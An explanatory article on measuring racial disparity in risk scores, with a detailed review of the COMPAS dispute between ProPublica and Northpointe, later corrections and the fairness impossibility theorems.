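# Racial bias in recidivism prediction, child-maltreatment screening, search advertising and face recognition: the landmark cases

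## How racial disparity in an automated system is measured

Courts, welfare agencies, advertisers and police forces in the United States use software to estimate who will commit another crime or which child is in danger, choose which advertisement a person sees, and assess whether two photographs show the same face. A racial disparity is a measured difference in how such a system scores, treats or misjudges racial groups. These disparities became a public controversy in the 2010s, largely because of these four kinds of system.

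The earliest of these cases concerned online advertising. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) reported that Google searches for names common among Black Americans more often brought up ads hinting at an arrest record. In 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica, drew attention to COMPAS, a score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began scoring reports of child maltreatment with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help staff decide which ones to investigate. In 2018 researchers published error rates for commercial face analysis by skin type and sex, and in 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tested 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test*.

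As far as anyone has shown, none of the four systems takes a person's race as a direct input. The evidence for this is strongest for the AFST. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists every weighted variable in the tool's second version, and race is not among them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that the first version did not use race either. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's article *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) names race among the factors behind the score, but the published list contradicts it.

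The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions, none of them about race, but the developer, Northpointe, kept the exact calculations secret. The evidence on whether the search ads used race is mostly the companies' word. In statements added to MIT Technology Review's *Racism is Poisoning Online Ad Delivery, Says Harvard Professor* (2013), Google denied any racial profiling, and the advertiser, Instant Checkmate, said it had no technology for connecting a name with a race. Face recognition systems work from photographs, which show skin and features whether or not anyone attaches a race label.

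### The error measures

In a hypothetical example, a court releases 100 people. A tool gives each of them a risk score, a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of a future event, in this case a new arrest. The tool flags the 50 people whose scores are above a chosen threshold. Over the next two years, police rearrest 40 people, 30 of whom had been flagged.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
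|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that experiences the event, here 40 in 100, or 40%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with no new arrest who were flagged, 20/60 or 33%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest who were not flagged, 10/40 or 25%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, 30/50 or 60%.

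The denominators are easy to mix up. Among the flagged people, 40% had no new arrest, while 33% of the people with no new arrest were flagged. Both figures describe the same 20 people, and a news report could call either one the rate of false alarms. The FPR matters most to someone who will not be arrested again and wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway. The PPV matters to the judge, who has to decide how much weight to give a flag.

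These quantities go by several names. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that each has a complement that carries the same information, so two groups with equal FNRs also have equal true positive rates (here 30/40), a condition computer scientists call equal opportunity. Equality of PPV is called predictive parity.

Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is a poor guide to disparity. In the table it is 70%. In a second group of 100, also with 40 people rearrested, the tool might flag only 30 people, 20 of whom are rearrested. Accuracy would again be 70%, but the FPR would drop to 10/60, or 17%, and the FNR would double to 50%. The tool would wrongly flag more people in the first group and miss more people in the second who are later rearrested.

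The error rates depend on the threshold. If the court raises it so that the tool flags 30 people in the original group, 22 of whom are later arrested, the FPR falls from 33% to 13% and the FNR rises from 25% to 45%, even though the scores are the same. Face recognition has the same trade-off, but its errors are counted over comparisons of photographs instead of people. NIST defines a false positive, or false match, as the "incorrect association of two subjects", and a false negative as a failure to link two photographs of one person. A stricter threshold moves the false positive rate towards zero and the false negative rate towards 100%. This is true of both one-to-one matching, which compares a photograph with a single other, and one-to-many matching, which searches a whole stored collection, called the gallery.

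The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, so an AUC of 50% is no better than chance. Because AUC measures ranking, two groups can have the same AUC but very different false positive rates if one group's scores are higher overall and more of its members score above the threshold.

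### Calibration

A risk score is calibrated in the strict sense if it equals the probability of the outcome, so that 40 in 100 people with a score of 0.4 will have the outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* writes this as P[Y = 1 | S = s] = s, where S is the score and Y = 1 means that the outcome occurred. Many risk scores are only ranks, from 1 to 10 or 1 to 20, and not probabilities. A more useful test for these is whether people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to, and this is usually what "calibration" means in arguments about race.

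The course notes *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems* use school grades to explain the appeal of a score that means the same thing for everyone. Two students receive an A-minus, but the instructor privately thinks only one is ready for the next course, having raised the other's grade for an irrelevant reason. The same grade then means different things for the two students. A judge who reads a risk score of 7 likewise wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant.

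Calibration and equal PPV are closely related, but a score can satisfy one without the other because PPV combines everyone above the threshold. Suppose a score of 6 means a 50% chance of rearrest in both groups and a score of 9 means 80%. If the flagged people in one group mostly have scores of 6 and those in the other mostly have scores of 9, the PPVs will differ even though every score means the same thing for both groups.

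Which measure should take priority depends on what happens after a person is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means someone is detained needlessly, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. The choice matters because an imperfect tool cannot equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive value when base rates differ between groups. This conflict was central to the COMPAS dispute.

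All of these measures also depend on knowing the outcome for everyone in the table, but some outcomes are often unknown. A defendant in jail has little chance to be rearrested, and a county that does not investigate a report may never learn what was happening in the home. Error rates then describe only the people whose outcomes were recorded.

### Why leaving race out does not remove disparity

Deleting the race column from a dataset usually leaves other variables that carry much of the same information, known as proxies. Where Black and white residents live in different neighbourhoods, a postcode reveals a good deal about race, so a model that scores some postcodes higher can produce racial disparities without using race directly. A firm could also use proxies to discriminate on purpose. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*,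 Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) calls this "algorithmic red-lining", after the old practice of refusing loans by district.

An automated system can produce racial disparities without anyone intending it. Matthew, Miller and Tucker describe an ad-targeting algorithm that identified Black users by the cultural content they engaged with. It was more successful in former slave states, where that engagement differed more by race, so it profiled more users there as African-American relative to the population. The researchers conclude that restricting the collection of racial data will not work, because proxies for race remain.

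Some proxies for race predict the outcome in their own right, and dropping them reduces accuracy. Tim Brennan, a co-founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that items such as poverty and joblessness can correlate with race, and that accuracy goes down without them. Allegheny County says it left race out because adding it did not make the score more accurate. The other variables may already have captured the predictive information in race, or race may have had little to add. The county warns that predictors such as criminal justice history may correlate with race because of institutional bias.

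If the recorded outcome is more frequent in one group, even a perfect predictor of it will flag a larger share of that group's members. To compare error rates by race, an auditor needs race data or a proxy for it, such as the first names Sweeney used.

### Disparity, bias and the law

A disparity is a difference in scores, errors or treatment, whatever its cause. It is bias when the facts the system is meant to track do not justify it. NIST uses the term "demographic differential", which does not imply bias. NIST says an algorithm shows a differential when it is better at matching two photographs of the same person in some demographic groups than in others.

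Deciding whether a disparity is warranted requires choosing what to hold constant. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, accept that a gap in investigation rates may be warranted if the children in one group face greater risk. They call a disparity unwarranted when it remains between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Nobody can observe that potential directly, so a researcher has to estimate it or use a recorded event instead, and the record itself may be biased. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, comparing people with equal arrest records will hide part of the bias. Ignoring a real difference in risk makes bias look larger than it is. In many disputes over these systems, both sides accept the same raw numbers but disagree about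 which facts belong in the comparison.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, whether openly or through a proxy chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact means that a rule that doesn't mention race disadvantages one racial group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. Zuiderveen Borgesius matches the two with direct and indirect discrimination in European law. He also notes that discrimination can be hard to detect in practice, because a customer turned down by an online bank sees only one refusal and cannot tell whether the system refuses a whole group more often. Detecting a pattern requires collecting many decisions.

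The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the ban on job discrimination, has a numerical test for disparity. According to Sweeney, an employer may be responsible for discrimination if the ratio of a practice's effects on two groups is below 80%. An employer who hires 50 of every 100 white applicants and 35 of every 100 Black applicants has a ratio of 35/50, or 70%, which is below the threshold. The test compares hiring rates, not error rates, so a hiring tool could pass it and still wrongly reject qualified Black applicants more often than qualified white ones. "Disparate impact" remains the usual legal term for racial disparity caused by a system that does not use race as an input, although federal agencies have pulled back from enforcing disparate-impact rules since 2025.

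### Two comparisons

Studies of these systems compare outcomes between racial groups, and compare the system with the people who made the decisions before it. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that caseworkers on their own investigated 50% of reports about Black children and 38% of reports about white children, and that with a score they investigate 46% and 40%. There is still a gap of 6 points between the groups, but it is half the 12-point gap before the score was introduced.

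Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the AFST, stress the comparison with human decisions because policymakers need to know whether an algorithm makes disparities worse than the human-only process it replaces. Zuiderveen Borgesius agrees that the choice of comparison matters, since an algorithm may look good compared with real people, who sometimes discriminate, but bad compared with an ideal world without discrimination. He adds that the ideal remains the goal.

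The comparison with earlier decisions is also harder to carry out, because it needs records from before the change and some assurance that nothing else changed at the same time. It can also be circular if it relies on the model's own ratings. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), call screeners without the tool sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases on for investigation, but the model itself had rated those cases retrospectively. The figure is more informative alongside an outcome, and the county's earlier document reports that only 1% of those low-risk referrals led to a child's placement outside the home within two years. The comparison hardly applies to search ads, because people never selected them by hand.

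### Where disparity can enter

Finding a disparity does not locate its source. There are several places to look, and more than one may be at work in the same system:

- The target outcome, meaning the recorded event that the model learns to predict. It may differ from what the users care about, and officials may record it more readily for one group.
- The input data, which may hold more information about one group, or carry the traces of earlier unequal treatment.
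- User behaviour, where a system adjusts itself to what people click on or choose.
- The training images, if a face system learns from many more pictures of some groups than of others.
- The threshold, since a single cut-off can produce different error rates in groups whose scores are spread differently.
- The people acting on the output, who may follow a score for one group and overrule it for another.

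## What ProPublica found in Broward County's COMPAS scores

COMPAS is short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Tim Brennan, then a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded the company in 1989 and sold it in 2011. Brennan wanted a tool that covered the major theories of why people commit crimes, so COMPAS includes questions about a person's family, friends and attitudes as well as their criminal record. According to ProPublica, he later testified in a Wisconsin case that he had not designed it for sentencing, although he had gradually become more open to its use in court.

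### From questionnaire to score

Defendants answer some of the 137 questions themselves, and the rest of the answers come from criminal records. The questionnaire asks whether a parent ever went to jail, how many friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that "A hungry person has a right to steal". Most of the answers don't affect the two recidivism scores, one for any new crime and one for violent crime. The violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 questions, according to *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020).

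Northpointe groups related items into subscales and then adds the subscales up, along with two facts about age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, take the formula for the violence score from the company's guide for practitioners. In shorter notation it is:

V = w₁H + w₂N + w₃E − w₄A − w₅F

V is the raw violence score. H, N and E are the subscales for past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. A is the person's current age, and F is their age at first arrest. The weights, w₁ to w₅, are secret. The minus signs mean that people who are older, or who were older at their first arrest, get lower scores. The general score has the same structure, but its subscales cover criminal involvement, work and education, and substance abuse. Neither score uses the current charge, so a person with no record who faces a kidnapping charge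 can get the lowest score.

The software converts the raw result into a decile from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a reference population, the norm group. An agency picks its norm group when it sets up the system, and Northpointe's *FAQ Document* (2012) lists jail inmates, prison inmates and people under community supervision among the options. An 8 therefore means that a person's raw score is higher than those of roughly 70% of the norm group, not that the person has an 80% chance of rearrest. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

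Broward County, Florida, which includes Fort Lauderdale, adopted COMPAS in 2008. Its jails were crowded, and instead of building another, the sheriff's office wanted to identify people whom judges could safely release before trial. Since then nearly everyone arrested there has received a score soon after booking, which the judge sees at the release hearing. How much the scores affected decisions is uncertain. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of these hearings, told ProPublica he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. Rudin and colleagues say the county was using a score meant for parole decisions to decide pretrial release.

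COMPAS is still in use, and not only in courts. Staff at a county jail in New Mexico use it to set an inmate's security level within 72 hours of admission, according to a draft report written for the jail, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026). Severson also says that hundreds of US jurisdictions use COMPAS for pretrial, sentencing and prison decisions, but cites documents from 2009 and 2019 for this.

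### How ProPublica built its dataset

*Machine Bias* opened with two people arrested in Broward County for minor thefts. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. Borden had a juvenile record of misdemeanours, while Prater had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

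Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and there was little research to consult. Researchers at Florida State University had studied Broward's scores in 2010 and called their accuracy "equivalent" across races, but they did not check whether the tool wrongly labelled one group high risk more often. ProPublica set out to check this, and its companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method.

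ProPublica chose Broward because it was a large county that used COMPAS before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. It requested and received the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept only the 11,757 assessed before trial. It then looked each person up in the county's online court records by name and date of birth, and used jail and prison records to work out when the person was free. In a random sample of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong. It used the sheriff's office's classifications of race.

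According to Northpointe's guide, the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, so ProPublica used a two-year window. It counted people as recidivists if police arrested them for a new offence in that time, using arrest as a proxy for offending. Traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court date did not count. ProPublica removed people it could not match to a case and those without two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people for its error tables.

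For the tables, ProPublica counted every score of 5 or more as "higher risk" because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

### The error tables

These are the counts for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | Low risk (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
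| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled 44.85% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795; ProPublica's article gave 44.9%) and 23.5% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) higher risk, a false positive rate almost twice as high for Black defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 47.7% of white defendants (461 of 966) low risk, a false negative rate 1.7 times as high for white defendants.

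The same table shows a much smaller difference in positive predictive value. Among those labelled higher risk, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%) had a new arrest. ProPublica reported both percentages, and Northpointe based its defence on their similarity.

The gap in false positives remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, and not medium scores, as higher risk. The rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the Black rate went from about twice the white rate to about three times. The violence score had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. It also predicted poorly for both races, since only 20% of the people it rated medium or high were later arrested for a violent crime.

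ProPublica's description of the general score as "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" is less sound. It is based on the score's positive predictive value (PPV) for the whole sample: 61% of flagged people had a new arrest. Flagging people by coin flip would have given a PPV of about 45%, because 45% of the sample had a new arrest. Overall, 65% of the score's predictions were correct.

### Barenstein's correction

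In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) reported a mistake in the dataset, which many researchers were by then using to test definitions of fairness. The two-year file included people who could not have had two years of follow-up. ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so the file should have excluded everyone screened after 1 April 2014. ProPublica removed those people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did.

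The rule wrongly included 998 people, all of whom had been rearrested. Removing them reduces the sample from 7,214 people to 6,216, the number rearrested within two years from 3,251 to 2,253, and the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

| | ProPublica's sample | Corrected sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| FPR | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| FNR | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| PPV | 61% | 52% |
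| PPV, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| PPV, white defendants | 59% | 49% |

Removing the 998 people cannot change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people with no new arrest. It could have changed the false negative rate, which is calculated from everyone who was rearrested, including all 998. That rate barely moved because COMPAS had labelled 62% of the 998 higher risk, almost the same share as among the other rearrested people (63%).

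The correction does change PPV, the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, because it removes only people with a new arrest. ProPublica's sample had 2,035 flagged people with a new arrest and 1,282 without. Removing 623 people from the first group leaves 1,412 with a new arrest out of 2,694 flagged. After the correction, nearly half of the people COMPAS labelled higher risk had no new arrest within two years.

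ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction, because the gaps in FPR and FNR between Black and white defendants barely change. The correction matters more for arguments about PPV, where the difference between the groups grows from about 4 points to about 6. Northpointe used the same data in its reply to ProPublica and did not notice the mistake either.

Barenstein lists other flaws that nobody has fully explained. ProPublica dropped the last 756 people in its pretrial file for no apparent reason, and its records may miss people who left Florida and were arrested elsewhere. It also calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of on the day of the COMPAS screening, which makes everyone look older than they were when they were scored. The age error matters for the other half of ProPublica's case, which depended on adjusting for age.

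### Where "45 percent more likely" comes from

The false positive rate could be higher for Black defendants because those in the data were younger or had longer records. To test this, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay fixed. The outcome was a medium or high score, and the factors were race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. The model covered 6,172 people, 45.5% of whom had a new arrest, so the sample probably contains the error that Barenstein found.

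The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. Coefficients in this kind of model are on a logarithmic scale, so a Black defendant's odds of a medium or high score were about 1.61 times (e^0.477) those of a white defendant who matched on the other factors.

Odds are not probabilities, and "61% more likely" would have been wrong. ProPublica's figure of 45% can be reproduced from the model's constant, −1.526, which describes a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no new arrest:

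- His odds of a medium or high score are e^−1.526, or 0.217, which is a probability of 0.217/1.217, or 17.9%.
- For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the odds are 0.217 × 1.61, or 0.350, which is a probability of 0.350/1.350, or 25.9%.
- The ratio of 25.9% to 17.9% is 1.45, so he is 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

The 45% difference applies only to this baseline. With five prior offences instead of none, the model's probabilities are 45% for the white man and 57% for the Black man, a relative difference of 26%. The odds ratio is 1.61 in both cases. ProPublica nevertheless presented the 45% difference as applying to Black defendants in general.

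The coefficient also does not imply that COMPAS used race. The regression did not include employment, education or drug use, all of which feed into the general score. If Black and white defendants answered questions on these topics differently, the effect would show up in the coefficient for race.

### The objection about age

Rudin and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that ProPublica's regression sorted people into only three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. It therefore treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, although COMPAS gives younger people higher scores. The median age at assessment in Broward was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, according to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), an earlier version of their article. If Black defendants were also younger within the broad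 groups, the race coefficient would include part of the effect of age. Age also complicates the comparison of Borden with Prater, who was 23 years older.

To find out how much age mattered, Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the score. They began with people who had no criminal history before the current arrest, because age should account for nearly all of their raw scores. The lowest raw scores at each age formed a bent line, rather than the straight line they would form if the formula in Northpointe's guide were exact. The general score fell by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, 0.033 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. Age differences among young adults, whom ProPublica's middle group included with people in their forties, therefore had a large effect on the score.

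In its response, Northpointe called the formula in its guide an informal description and said that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that the real model transforms age.

They then subtracted the estimated effect of age from the score and tried to use criminal history to predict the remainder, with and without race. Adding race hardly improved the predictions. The typical error of one model, a random forest, fell only from 0.533 to 0.524 points. They conclude that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS probably depends on race weakly, if at all.

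This conclusion is less secure than the finding about age. A modest but consistent difference between two groups can leave the typical error almost unchanged when most of the variation is within each group. The researchers also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, which they expected to correlate strongly with race. Their criminal history data explained surprisingly little of the score. Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the link with criminal history became somewhat clearer. They call their conclusion about race a hypothesis, which only the company can check.

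The secrecy also makes mistakes in individual scores hard to catch. One man in the Broward data had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but still got a violence risk score of 1. The researchers suspect that someone entered his history wrongly or left it out, but they cannot be sure without the formula.

Their criticism of the age groups applies only to the regression, because the error tables don't adjust for age. But age can produce unequal error rates too. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants, roughly half the gaps in COMPAS. They report that a simple model using age and the number of prior offences is as unequal as COMPAS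 on ProPublica's measures.

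## Why COMPAS could be called both fair and unfair

Northpointe accepted ProPublica's counts but argued that ProPublica had calculated the wrong percentages from them. In its reply (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016), the company cited the similar positive predictive values, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, as evidence that the higher-risk label meant much the same thing for both groups.

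A judge at a release hearing can't use a false positive rate directly, because nobody knows yet who will stay free of arrest. In passages that ProPublica quoted, Northpointe said the errors ProPublica measured were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". It called the racial gap in them "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. The company, now called equivant, has kept to this position. CUNY's *Case Study*, a teaching guide, lists a 2024 document in which equivant defends COMPAS as fair.

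### A rejoinder from outside the company

In September 2016 three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected ProPublica's conclusion. They said they were not advocating for COMPAS. Their worry was that a flawed story would turn policymakers against risk tools in general, which they thought could help reduce imprisonment. They reanalysed 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and compared the share with a new arrest at each risk level:

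| COMPAS risk level | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |
| All | 39% | 52% |

Flores and colleagues complained that ProPublica had ignored the accepted test for bias, which comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. A researcher fits a line relating scores to outcomes in each group, then compares the slopes and intercepts. If the slopes match, each extra point adds the same amount of risk in both groups. If the intercepts match too, any given score goes with the same risk in both. By this standard, a group's higher average score is not bias if its members have the outcome more often.

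For general recidivism, a given COMPAS score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants. In a model with only age, sex and race, a Black defendant's odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times a white defendant's. Adding the COMPAS score lowered the ratio to 1.09, which was no longer statistically significant. The slope relating scores to new arrests was nearly the same for both groups, and the AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. The groups differed more for violent crime. Among people rated high risk for violence, 47% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence, so the label understated Black defendants' arrest rate relative to white defendants'.

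Flores and colleagues also objected to the sample. Northpointe had developed the general recidivism scale on people under supervision after their cases were decided, such as probationers. COMPAS has a separate scale for pretrial failure, but ProPublica had tested the general scale on people awaiting trial. It had also left out arrests for missing court, which pretrial tools normally try to predict. ProPublica said in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it had limited the analysis to pretrial scores because that was the score's main use in Broward.

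The objection is a fair criticism of the county, but it does little to defend COMPAS. If people awaiting trial are the wrong sample for testing whether COMPAS is biased, then Flores and colleagues, who used the same people, couldn't rule out bias either.

### ProPublica's answer

Northpointe criticised ProPublica for counting medium scores as higher risk, as did Flores and colleagues. ProPublica replied that the disparity was starker when it counted only high scores, and the results in Flores and colleagues' rejoinder support this. Counting only high scores, they found false positive rates of 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

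Two of ProPublica's other answers were mistaken. To show that its finding did not depend on base rates, it calculated likelihood ratios, which divide the share flagged as higher risk among people with a new arrest by the share flagged among people without one. The ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. Its own table shows the opposite: 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending above the group's overall odds, which were lower for white defendants.

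ProPublica also wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" and 23% of comparable white ones. Those figures are actually the shares of Black and white defendants with no new arrest who had been labelled higher risk. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not arrested again.

Flores and colleagues had the stronger argument on one technical point, ProPublica's further claim that the link between score and reoffending differed by race. ProPublica based that claim on a result with a p-value of 0.0578. That misses even the usual cut-off of 0.05, and a stricter cut-off would be reasonable in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

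### Why equal predictive value forces unequal errors

The same counts produced nearly equal predictive values and very unequal false positive rates, and neither side's mistakes explain how. Chouldechova (2017) explained it in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* using only the two-by-two table. The explanation starts with a group of N people with base rate p.

- The number of people with a new arrest is pN. The tool misses a share FNR of them and flags the rest, so the number of true positives is (1 − FNR) × pN.
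- Among flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives. For each true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
- The number of people with no new arrest is (1 − p)N, and the FPR is the number of false positives divided by this.

Multiplying the true positives by (1 − PPV)/PPV and dividing by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

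This is true of any such table, whatever produced the flags. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs, so the FPR must differ too. The last column below shows what would have happened if COMPAS's PPV and FNR had been the same for white defendants as they were for Black defendants.

| | Black | White | White, with Black PPV and FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 51.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
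| p / (1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.588 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 0.720 |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% | 27.5% |

If a tool had identical PPV and FNR for both races, the gap would shrink from 21 percentage points to 17, so most of the disparity ProPublica reported would remain as long as the base rates differed this much. Barenstein's correction changes the base rates and predictive values, but the identity also applies to his table.

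Chouldechova considers ways to even out the errors. If the tool kept PPV equal and lowered the Black false positive rate to match the white rate, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who are later arrested again, compared with 28% now. The alternative is to let PPV differ. If both groups had the false positive and false negative rates of ProPublica's whole sample, 32.3% and 37.4%, then 67% of flagged Black defendants and 56% of flagged white defendants would be arrested again. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the same flag more seriously for a Black defendant.

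### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result is about a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share v of the people who receive score v have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
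- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

ProPublica in effect complained that COMPAS failed the two balance conditions, and its defenders replied that it was calibrated. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. In a calibrated score, the average score in a group equals its base rate: 100 people who each score 0.3 include 30 who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

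(1 − p)x + py = p, and so x = (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the same y gives a different x in each group unless y = 1. In that case x = 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues make assumptions that favor the tool. They suppose that it has the true probability for every combination of facts about a person, and they let it use race and assign people with identical facts to different scores at random. The result covers any method of scoring, so a judge who wrote down probabilities unaided would face the same limit. COMPAS scores are ranks, so the theorem applies to them only after someone converts each rank into a rearrest rate. Even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

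If groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. The paper gives the example of a score that assigns everyone the base rate, which meets all three but can't distinguish people by risk.

These results only partly support the common claim that the COMPAS gap was unavoidable, because the size of the gap depends on accuracy. If COMPAS had the Black group's false negative rate for everyone but a positive predictive value of 90%, the false positive rates would be about 8% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, with the same base rates. The theorems also take recorded arrests as given, though those records may be distorted. They don't determine which fairness condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending a choice.

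To avoid the conflict, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) have since proposed a condition called Spanning in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. It is weaker than calibration and compatible with equal error rates even in non-trivial cases. However, a score could meet it without being calibrated, and Northpointe's defenders valued calibration.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. A group's false positive rate depends on how risk is spread across all its members, including people far from the threshold whose treatment is not in dispute. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

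Suppose a tool predicts everyone's risk exactly and flags anyone whose risk is 50% or more. There are two groups of 100 people, and each person's risk is either 60% or 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with 60% risk (all flagged) | 60 | 30 |
| People with 20% risk (none flagged) | 40 | 70 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 24 | 12 |
| All people with no new arrest | 56 | 68 |
| FPR | 43% | 18% |
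| PPV | 60% | 60% |

The tool estimates everyone's risk correctly and applies the same standard to everyone, but its false positive rates are even more unequal than those of COMPAS in Broward. A court would have to release about 35 of group A's 60 higher-risk members to lower that group's rate to 18%, while still detaining everyone in group B with the same risk. It would have to detain about 21 members of group B with a risk of only 20% to raise that group's rate to 43%. Either way, the court would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

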